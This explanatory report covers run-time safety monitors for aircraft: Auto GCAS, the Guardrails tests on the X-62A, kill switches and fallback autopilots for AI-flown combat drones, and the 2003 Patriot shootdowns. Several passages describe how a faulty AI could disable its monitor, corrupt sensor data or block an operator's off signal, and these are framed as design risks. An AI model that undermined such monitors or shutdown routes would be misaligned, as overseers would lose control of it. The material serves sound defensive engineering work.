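Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, according to Hobbs and Li's paper, which has the latest count from Air Force researchers. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the same figures in *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli branch says "at least" 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. An earlier Air Force Research Laboratory count listed 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* also reports that the system saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

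Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and a pilot who faints sometimes wakes in time to recover. On 8 December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot without Auto GCAS lost consciousness and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, but came round after repeated calls from his wingman and landed safely, NOWnews reports. Auto GCAS acts so late that a pilot who is still unconscious when it triggers is unlikely to wake in time. In one of the first saves, it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The save counts are therefore believable, even though they come from organisations that developed the system.

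A count of saves does not measure how often the system failed to activate when it was needed. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. This figure describes what the system can do when it is fitted and working, and it comes from the laboratory that created the system.

According to Air Combat Command, Mapes's research helped win approval for the system. He concluded that each dollar spent on it would save the Air Force $65 in replacement aircraft.

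Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy is to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades on the F-16. Taiwan has had to wait because its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and the monitor needs a digital connection to take over. After an F-16V crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026, Taiwan's defence minister said installation should begin by the end of the year and finish in 2027. Huang cautioned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because a failed mission computer would have disabled it anyway.

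### The safe set and the switch

Auto GCAS is one example of run-time assurance, and engineers can apply the same method to other hazards. They start from the safe set, meaning all the states from which the backup can still recover. A state here is a combination of position, speed and attitude. For the simple dive, with the aircraft already level and at height *H* above the ground, the safe set is every state in which

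*H* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0

An aircraft 300 metres above the ground and descending at 150 metres per second is inside the set, with 19 metres to spare. At 160 metres per second it would need 320 metres to stop its descent, so it is outside the set and will crash.

Mountains do not fit a formula this neat. Auto GCAS instead finds out whether a state is safe by simulating the recovery during the flight. Engineers write *h* for the margin, which here is the height above the buffered terrain. The state is safe if two things are true:

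- *h* stays at or above zero at every moment of the simulated recovery.
- The recovery ends in a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as a steady climb.

Without the second requirement, the monitor might approve a path that cleared one ridge and left the aircraft too slow to clear the next.

The monitor then applies the switching rule to each of the pilot's commands, which keeps the aircraft in the safe set at every step. If a command leads to a safe state, the aircraft stays in the set. If not, the backup takes over while the aircraft is still in the set and, by definition, can keep it there. The argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller behaves, so it applies equally to a student pilot and a neural network.

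The monitor depends on an accurate simulation of the aircraft's path, and Hobbs and colleagues note that small errors matter more the further ahead it predicts. The computer also checks the path only at separate points. At 250 metres per second, with a check every tenth of a second, those points are 25 metres apart, and a narrow ridge could fall between them. More frequent checks or a larger buffer reduce this risk, but a larger buffer also makes the monitor act earlier.

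### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch gives the pilot either full control or none. Near the edge of the safe set, it can also flip rapidly between the two, which wears out moving parts and makes for a rough flight. The main alternative changes the primary controller's command only as far as safety requires, usually with a control barrier function. This is a measure of the remaining margin, together with a rule about how fast that margin may shrink. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, use a general version of the rule. In its simplest form it is

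rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

where *k* is a positive number that the designers choose. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose the filter limits the aircraft's descent rate to *kh*, where *h* is the height above a minimum altitude and *k* is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may then descend at up to 100 metres per second when it is 1,000 metres above the minimum, at up to 30 when it is 300 metres above, and not at all at the minimum. If the pilot commands 60 metres per second at 300 metres, the filter reduces the rate to 30, because it selects the permitted command closest to the pilot's.

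The stick affects the descent rate only indirectly, by changing the load on the wings. In such cases, McQuinn and colleagues apply the rule in stages until they reach a quantity that the controls affect directly.

A gentler intervention has to begin earlier. An aircraft descending at 60 metres per second needs only 45 metres of height for a 5 g pull-up, or 75 with a half-second delay. A switch like the one in Auto GCAS could wait until about that height to intervene, while the filter with *k* at 0.1 starts to restrict the same descent at 600 metres.

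Raising *k* makes the filter act later, but *k* is limited by how quickly the aircraft can slow its descent. In the 150-metre-per-second dive, with 40 metres per second squared available, the largest workable *k* is about 0.27. The filter would then begin to act at about 560 metres, twice the height needed for the pull-up. Other versions of the rule can reduce this height somewhat by having the aircraft pull up harder near the end. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so they may find a late, abrupt switch less of a nuisance than a smooth filter that restricts every descent.

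### The Guardrails flight tests

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* on flight tests of Guardrails, a filter that combines the two approaches. They flew it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing new flight-control software. AI has flown the X-62A in other tests, but in these a human pilot flew and Guardrails supervised. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

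The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. Guardrails keeps simulating this turn, finds the smallest margin *h* along it and mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

The backup's share, *λ*, is e^(−*βh*), where *h* is the margin and *β* sets how sharply the share rises near a limit. With *β* at 1, the share is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at a margin of zero.

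Mixing two reasonable commands can produce a bad one. For example, the average of a hard left and a hard right is straight ahead. Guardrails avoids this by using only the backup's command at the edge of the safe set. Singletary and colleagues derive the method from control barrier functions, but their software mixes commands instead of searching for the smallest possible change. Mixing takes less computation, which helps with an aircraft model that has eight variables.

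The tests covered three kinds of limit in 14 scenarios over five flights. Load had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, and altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The third limit was a geofence, with the margin measured as the time left before the aircraft would cross it. The pilot tried to break the limits.

| Limits enforced | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Pulled back hard on the stick | The command stayed within limits, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a g |
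| Altitude | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with mild bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | The aircraft turned and flew alongside the fence |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about five degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, respecting both limits |
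| All three | Made repeated attempts, in one test over ten minutes | The aircraft respected the fence and floor, with slight load overshoots |

Guardrails controlled the load by capping the command at 4 g. The real aircraft's response is more complicated than the simplified model's, so the load briefly exceeded the cap. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes and suggest adding a safety margin inside the load limit, or using a better model, to remove the overshoots.

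The aircraft bounced because the pilot's commands were mixed with the backup's. As the pilot pushed the aircraft down towards the floor, the backup's share rose and the aircraft climbed. As the margin above the floor grew, the pilot's share rose again and the aircraft sank. Giving the backup more authority near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control there. The backup's share stayed below 100% throughout the altitude test.

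Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, a drawback of a gentle filter. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the three limits covered. The model ignored wind and did not track changes in airspeed, although the radius of the backup turn depends on speed. As a remedy, Singletary and colleagues propose limits on the nose angle and the angle of attack, each of which would be another condition to test.

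Fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate, so the case for Guardrails rests mainly on its mathematics and on how well the model matches the aircraft. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that sells safety software for robots, so independent tests would be valuable. A pilot who tries to cross a boundary is a better stand-in for a faulty AI than one who flies normally, but still moves the stick as a human would. The proof assumes that the primary controller's commands do not jump as the aircraft's state changes, and an AI that switched suddenly between manoeuvres could break that assumption.

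### When limits conflict

In one of the combined tests, the pilot reached the altitude floor and demanded a very hard pull-up. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but capped it at 4 g, and the aircraft had enough height to stay above the floor within that limit.

When an aircraft is too low, no command can both respect its g limit and avoid the ground. For example, if an aircraft with a 4 g limit is 300 metres above the ground and descending at 150 metres per second with its wings level, a 5 g pull-up would need 281 metres, but a 4 g pull-up would need 375 because the net upward acceleration is only about 30 metres per second squared.

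The load limit also affects the geofence. In a level turn, a steeper bank requires a higher load, so a 4 g limit restricts the bank to about 75 degrees. At 200 metres per second, the tightest possible turn then has a radius of about 1,100 metres. With a 2 g limit, the radius would be about 2,350 metres, and the aircraft would have to start turning more than a kilometre earlier. Designers who calculate the load limit and the geofence separately could therefore set the geofence to trigger too late.

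Guardrails handles conflicts between limits by checking one backup manoeuvre against the fence, floor and ceiling together and using the smallest margin. The manoeuvre already respects the load cap. An aircraft that starts inside the combined safe set should never reach a point where the limits conflict. But a gust, damage or a newly drawn no-fly zone could put it outside that set, and the smallest margin does not determine which limit to break.

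Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle such conflicts. One uses a separate monitor for each limit and a selector that responds to the most urgent danger first. This design is easier to check and upgrade, but an aircraft that pulls up to avoid a hill may then cross a geofence that an earlier turn would have avoided. The other uses a single integrated monitor that can look for a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft within both limits, but this monitor takes much more time and money to develop.

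McQuinn and colleagues build a ranking of the limits into their filter's mathematics. Relaxing a lower-priority limit carries a very large penalty, so the filter does it only when no command satisfies every limit. At least one limit must stay absolute. They tested the method in simulations of a spacecraft turning to point its instruments and antenna, so the tests don't show how the ranking would work on an aircraft.

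With a pilot on board, avoiding the ground would normally take priority over staying inside a geofence. The choice is less obvious for an unmanned aircraft near a hostile border, because a crash would destroy the aircraft without killing a pilot, while crossing the border could start a confrontation. Commanders would have to decide before the flight, because the monitor would have only a second or two to apply their decision.

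### What makes the ground a favourable case

Auto GCAS relies on known physics and fixed, mapped terrain. Engineers can calculate how an F-16 responds to a 5 g pull. Their prediction has to hold for only a few seconds and does not depend on anyone's intentions.

Auto GCAS also deals with only one hazard, collision with the ground. Mid-air collisions, which the Air Force Research Laboratory says account for about 24% of F-16 losses, are harder to prevent because the other aircraft moves too. The laboratory's system for preventing them considers nine manoeuvres instead of one. A version that combines it with Auto GCAS succeeded in flight tests in 2017. Years later the laboratory reported that the combined system still could not enter service because the aircraft had no suitable encrypted data link for sharing their positions.

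Finally, a safe manoeuvre nearly always exists. The air above an F-16 is usually empty, and an aircraft in a dive generally has enough speed to climb. The manoeuvre is the same for every hill, pilots already learn it in training, and engineers can test it in advance. The designers could list the few exceptions, such as flying too slowly or refuelling behind a tanker, and in those cases they left the pilot in control.

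## Separating the AI from the rest of the aircraft

When Auto GCAS finishes a recovery, it returns control of the F-16 to the pilot. If a monitor disconnects an AI that is flying an aircraft, something else has to fly it. In the US Air Force's X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails, AI flew mock dogfights from 2022 to 2023 while pilots on board stood ready to take over. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jets that will accompany crewed fighters, will have nobody on board, so other software or a distant operator must take over from the AI.

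### Pilots on board the X-62A

The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI agents, programs that choose their own actions, flew the X-62A 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some fought a simulated adversary at long range, and others practised dogfighting against simulated AI opponents. In September 2023 an AI fought a human pilot in a real F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the AI began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

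During a test, the agent controlled the aircraft's pitch, roll and g. The safety pilots could disconnect it with a switch, and so could an automatic system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The Air Force installed new computers in 2022 so that the X-62A could run AI, but it did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

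Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) also says they never had to take over in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, so the total may be higher. None of these accounts gives the number of automatic trips.

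Twenty-one flights without an intervention are weak evidence that the AI was reliable. If pilots had to intervene on a fraction *p* of flights, the chance of 21 flights without an intervention would be (1 − *p*)²¹. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.13, so the record is compatible with a true rate of one intervention in eight flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of these flights, so they did not all test the same AI.

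The test flights are better evidence for the value of separation. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the safety trips key to the pace of testing, because the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness problems. Developers needed to make such changes quickly because the first flights differed in some ways from the simulations (DARPA, 2023).

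A short list of trigger conditions is less important for the X-62A, which has more than 200 limits. Many of them are simple thresholds on quantities such as load, airspeed, roll rate or the angle of a control surface, and engineers had more than two decades to find the ones that tripped needlessly. A false trip on the X-62A also does little harm, since the pilot takes over and the team can repeat the test. An uncrewed aircraft over hostile territory might have to abandon its mission after a false trip.

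In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its missile-evasion AI had flown more than 100 test points on the X-62A. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that test pilots on board can still disengage the AI and that the aircraft is due to receive a modern radar. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier X-62A work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

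### What a safety trip switches off

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines the boundary between the AI and its safeguards in a hypothetical test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network flies the X-62A or a similarly equipped Learjet up to a crewed aircraft and joins it in formation. The test has three monitors.

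| Monitor | What it watches | How it intervenes | After a safety trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety trips | The aircraft's own motion, such as load, airspeed and angle of attack | Disconnect the experimental system | The aircraft handles like an ordinary F-16 or Learjet |
| Collision and geofence filter | Distance to the lead aircraft and to the edge of the test range | Changes the network's command as little as possible | Off, together with the network |
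| Safety pilot | Everything visible from the cockpit | Takes the controls | Flying the aircraft |

The filter is independent of the network, but the safety trips turn both off together, as one experimental system. The pilot then has to avoid the other aircraft unaided. If the filter commanded a hard turn to prevent a collision and the turn exceeded a load limit, the trip would disconnect the filter mid-manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require designers to keep the filter's commands within the trips' limits.

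### Mission software and flight software

Collaborative Combat Aircraft use separate software for flight autonomy and mission autonomy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, describes flight autonomy as the basic functions that make sure "the aircraft flies and it's safe". Mission autonomy decides how to carry out the task a human has set, such as patrolling an area. The commander of the unit developing tactics for these aircraft compares mission autonomy to "the pilot in the seat".

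The government owns the standard that connects mission software to flight software, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Every aircraft that follows the standard must have flight autonomy that all mission software can connect to. When a human operator orders a take-off, for example, the mission software passes the order to the flight software, which performs the take-off. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes another connection, which lets the mission software exchange data with the aircraft's mission systems. Suppliers can therefore update mission software without changing the flight software.

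The Air Force awarded the first production contracts in June 2026, for General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the service hopes to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. Stassis's (2026) *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* reports that Anduril's Ohio factory completed its first aircraft on 27 July. Six companies may compete to supply the mission software. The Air Force has paid Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to begin, and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

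The best-known test of the boundary took place on 24 February 2026. An Anduril prototype took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, took over and completed a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's Lattice software, repeated the tests and landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) mentions a similar switch on General Atomics' MQ-20 drone, between Hivemind and a government-owned program. A third aircraft, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ, switched from Hivemind back to Northrop's software in flight.

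These tests show that different companies' software can work through the same boundary and that an aircraft can switch programs in flight. They do not show how long it takes to prepare a new combination of software and aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the project's own page, claims that teams can move software between aircraft types in hours instead of months. A Shield AI official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integration with a new aircraft takes weeks. The estimates may differ because they include different amounts of preparation.

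### Replacing software and switching it off

The stated aim of A-GRA in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* is to prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. The Air Force did not design it as a kill switch. Removing a supplier's model was a problem in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and replaceable software also makes that easier.

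When the crew swaps software, they choose a calm moment when the old software is working and the new software is ready to take over. In an emergency, the AI may have failed halfway through a turn, with no second mission program loaded.

To test a kill switch convincingly, testers would disconnect the mission software without warning, put nothing in its place and check whether the flight software could bring the aircraft home. The February flight came close to this if the flight software alone flew the aircraft to the predetermined point where Hivemind became active. Anduril said only that the aircraft flew there "autonomously", so it is unclear whether Lattice was already in control.

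The flight software can also be the part that fails. On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after take-off. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company traced the accident to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The prototypes resumed flying after safety reviews and software changes. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design for the CCA prototype. If the backup autopilot is faulty, switching off the mission AI cannot save the aircraft. The backup should therefore be a simple autopilot with a long record rather than a new, high-performance one.

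### Where engineers draw the boundary

Before engineers can separate an AI from the rest of an aircraft, they have to decide what counts as part of it. A target-recognition network may pass its results to a route planner, which passes a route to the autopilot. If only the network counts as the AI, switching it off leaves the planner working from old or missing data. Including the planner avoids this, but the backup then needs its own route. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, by Mutuel of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, raises the same difficulty on a slide that shows a drone-control network with the question "Where is the 'system under analysis?'" The network includes operators, friendly forces and other machines, any of which may depend on the AI's output.

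The monitor has to be outside the boundary, because an AI that has failed may be unable to detect its own failure. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, compare the standard ways of arranging monitors and backups in an aircraft. In one, a backup waits until the main system reports that it has failed. They doubt this suits AI, because the main system must recognise its own wrong answers, which is harder for AI than for conventional software. In another, a separate monitor checks the main system's output and disconnects the output if it is wrong. Aviation engineers assign each part a level that sets how strictly they must develop it, from A, the strictest, to E. With a separate monitor, they can develop the monitor to level A and the complex function to level C.

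Fenn and colleagues note that using a monitor alone assumes that losing a function is less serious than having it work incorrectly. That may be true of a navigation aid, but an AI that flies the aircraft needs a backup as well.

The AI can still interfere with the monitor and the backup if all three share a computer. For example, a faulty program might fill the memory or take all the processing time, stopping the monitor when the crew needs it. Partitioned computing prevents this by giving each program a fixed share of memory and processing time that no other program can use. Separate computers isolate the programs more strongly, but they add weight and need more power and cooling. The X-62A runs the autonomy software on a computer system added for that purpose, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

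The monitor should also get its readings directly from the sensors, because a program inside the boundary could corrupt or delay them. An operator's "off" signal should not reach the aircraft through a radio that the mission AI controls, because the AI can fail in a way that blocks the signal. The switch should sit between the AI and the flight controls, so that it works whatever the AI's computer is doing.

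Separate routes do not help if everything on board relies on satellite navigation. Hobbs and colleagues list its loss as a cause of both collisions and departures from permitted airspace. A backup with inertial sensors, which estimate position from the aircraft's own motion, could keep working for a while, but its error would grow.

When the switch operates, the backup autopilot must already have the aircraft's position, speed, fuel and weight. Its control settings must also be close to the current ones, or the aircraft may lurch as control changes. If the autopilot had to start up first, the aircraft would have no controller during the startup. An aircraft flying at 230 metres per second would travel 690 metres during a three-second delay.

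Operators also need practice. Gray's description of a safety trip suggests that a pilot who did not expect the alarming first seconds might fight a recovery that was working. An operator on the ground cannot feel the aircraft's motion and may see a delayed picture, so training should include unexpected disconnections. The operator also has to know which functions have stopped. If the mission AI was managing the radar, the display might still show targets that are no longer being updated.

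Mutuel's office distinguishes between AI actions that people can override and those they cannot, and expects to see only systems with the first kind. This rule is useful only if overriding the AI leaves the aircraft in a condition that a person or an autopilot can manage.

### Switching off the mission AI at three moments

Hobbs and colleagues sort dangerous commands into four types: a controller fails to give a necessary command, gives one in the wrong situation, gives one too early or too late, or continues one for too long or stops it too soon. Their method also applies to the command "off". The following examples use round figures for an imaginary CCA with a conventional autopilot.

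Suppose the drone is cruising level at 230 metres per second, far from other aircraft, when its mission AI starts to behave strangely. Switching the AI off is fairly safe, because the autopilot can hold height and heading for a minute while the operator checks the fuel and decides whether to bring the aircraft home.

If the radio link has failed, the autopilot might circle until the link returns and then follow a stored route home when the fuel reaches a set level. A circle takes a lot of space. In a level turn banked at angle *φ*, the radius is

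*r* = *v*²/(*g* × tan *φ*)

With a bank of 30 degrees, this gives a radius of about 9.3 kilometres, so the full circle is nearly 19 kilometres across. A drone flying parallel to a border 10 kilometres away would cross the border if it turned the wrong way. Planners therefore have to choose the direction of the turn in advance, along with a route home that avoids other traffic.

**Close formation.** Now suppose the drone is 200 feet to the right of a crewed fighter. In the Have Leash analysis, a wingman at this distance should close at less than 10 feet per second. At 10 feet per second, the drone would take 20 seconds to reach the fighter if both aircraft were flying straight and the autopilot held the drone's speed and heading. An alert pilot could move away in that time.

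If the fighter is banking 30 degrees to the right, towards the drone, there is much less time. The turn accelerates the fighter sideways at about 18.6 feet per second squared. If the AI goes off and the autopilot flies straight, the gap closes in

*t* = √(2 × 200/18.6) ≈ 4.6 seconds

Their paths then cross, and only a difference in height or in distance along the path prevents a collision. Holding height and heading was the right fallback in cruise but is dangerous here. The drone should turn right as well, away from the fighter, and perhaps descend.

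To steer the drone away from the fighter after the AI is shut off, the autopilot needs the fighter's position. If only the AI was tracking the fighter, that information is lost. A separate data link could provide it, but links can also fail, and the lack of a suitable encrypted link has already kept the F-16's combined collision-avoidance system out of service. A simpler solution is to assign each drone an escape direction before the flight. For example, a drone on the right would always break right and down, as long as no other aircraft is flying there. That condition is easy to meet in Have Leash, which has only two aircraft.

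Hobbs and colleagues also design the AI's normal behaviour to support the fallback. When the wingman is within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, it should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail and no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see it. These are preferences used in training the network, which the software does not strictly enforce. If the wingman strays above the lead aircraft, the pilot may lose sight of it just before having to take over.

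**Weapon release.** The hardest time for the monitor to disconnect the AI may be just after the operator has approved an attack, for example while the drone is opening its weapons bay to launch a radar-guided missile.

Before the missile leaves, the fallback should withdraw permission to fire, make the missile safe and close the bay. These steps cannot depend on the mission AI, so a conventional weapons controller should carry them out. The controller needs rules for every stage of the launch, because stopping partway could leave an armed missile hanging from an open bay. The AI would only be able to request a launch, so switching it off would prevent further requests without interrupting the controller.

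Switching off a drone's AI after the drone has launched a missile doesn't stop the missile. It may make matters worse, because some missiles rely on updates from the launching aircraft until their own radar can find the target. If the mission AI was sending those updates, the missile might continue towards the target's old position and search there. Designers could let a conventional system or another aircraft continue the updates, but this would be wrong if the monitor had switched off the AI for choosing the wrong target. Commanders need a rule for each case before the flight.

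The autopilot must also account for the missile's release, which makes the drone lighter and, if the missile came from one side, unbalanced. If it still used the old weight and balance figures, it would have the same kind of error that General Atomics found after the April crash.

### When the AI has no clean boundary

All these arrangements assume that engineers can isolate the AI. But a growing number of learned systems are end-to-end, meaning that one network turns sensor readings into commands for the controls, without separate parts for perception, planning and control. Critics of separation can argue that engineers couldn't remove the "mission" part of such a network and leave the "flight" part working, and that dividing the job among several programs would lose the performance that made the single network attractive.

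Fenn and colleagues treat an end-to-end network as a single channel that inherits every safety requirement of the function it performs. They think such a network might be acceptable where those requirements are minimal, as in a system with a very limited use. At moderate or higher levels, they think it probably isn't, because there is no agreed way to measure how often it fails.

Engineers usually draw the boundary around the whole network. A monitor can then check or replace the network's commands before they reach the engine and control surfaces, without knowing how the network produced them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests this in a simulation of the X-62A based on flight data. A neural network trained by trial and error commanded the throttle, roll rate and load. A filter adjusted those commands and, with suitable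 settings, prevented a collision and kept the aircraft inside a geofence.

This answer works for the X-62A because ordinary F-16 controls are available underneath the AI. If a future aircraft used one network for everything, including keeping itself stable, its designers would have to build a second control system solely as a fallback and update it as the aircraft changed, even though it might seldom be used. The single-network design would then lose much of its advantage in simplicity and cost.

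Separation can also reduce performance. The safety trips on the X-62A limit experiments to part of what an F-16 can do, to leave room for a recovery. At a given speed, the radius of the tightest level turn is proportional to 1/√(*n*² − 1), where *n* is the maximum load in g. If a monitor restricted a 9 g aircraft to 7 g, its tightest turn would be 29% wider, which could cause it to lose a dogfight.

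This loss may be smaller than it appears. In the simulations before the X-62A flights, the AI consistently beat human pilots, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that those simulations lacked rules against overloading the aircraft. The developers had to add them before the AI could fly a real jet. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from manoeuvres that would have damaged a real aircraft.

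*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* argues that a filter that makes small corrections also sacrifices less performance than a switch to a cautious backup. Developers can train the network with the filter running, so that the network learns to perform well within the limits. Have Leash would compare networks trained with and without the filter. A network trained with it may learn to rely on its corrections and fly badly if the filter stops. Switching off the filter alone would then be dangerous, so designers would have to disconnect both the network and the filter and hand the aircraft to a backup that had flown without either.

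## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries, US Army units that shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In both cases, people had the authority to stop the launch. A Patriot crew sits in a cabin on a truck and sees the sky only as symbols on a radar screen, whereas a safety pilot on the X-62A can look out of the cockpit and feel the aircraft move before deciding whether to disconnect the AI.

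Patriot identified targets by comparing each radar track with rules written by programmers, not by machine learning. The shootdowns are still relevant to AI because the crews had to check the machine's conclusion in the short time before it acted, a job that designers often give to the operators of AI weapons.

### The Tornado on 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, appeared to work when the ground crew tested it before take-off. On the way home, the aircrew also checked that the IFF switches were set correctly.

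As the pilot began to descend, the Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet at 2:48 a.m. local time. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly, according to the Royal Air Force.

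The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but it had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

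Accounts differ on which operating mode the battery was in. Patriot has two modes, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided to launch, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* describes an automated decision that the crew did not override in time.

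### The F/A-18 on 2 April

Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the sequence, citing a US Central Command summary. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and judged itself to be the target. Each report made the others more confident. Two Patriot missiles then destroyed the jet and killed White.

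According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), the second battery's screen showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery within seconds. The crew could have opened another display to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone had checked. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, relied on unnamed Army sources for his account of the shootdown.

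Central Command did not explain the misidentification. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes "ghost tracks" that could appear when Patriot radars near each other tracked the same aircraft. If this was the cause, the batteries' agreement was a common-cause failure, and the second radar made the crews more confident without making them more likely to be right.

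### A hold that became an order to fire

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode. The standby order was a kill switch that stopped the weapon while the radar and computer kept working. Its effect depended on both settings:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
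|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only meant to prepare for a launch. But the launchers' standby status was all that kept the system from firing, so the order caused the first available launcher to engage the F/A-18. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the few seconds he had.

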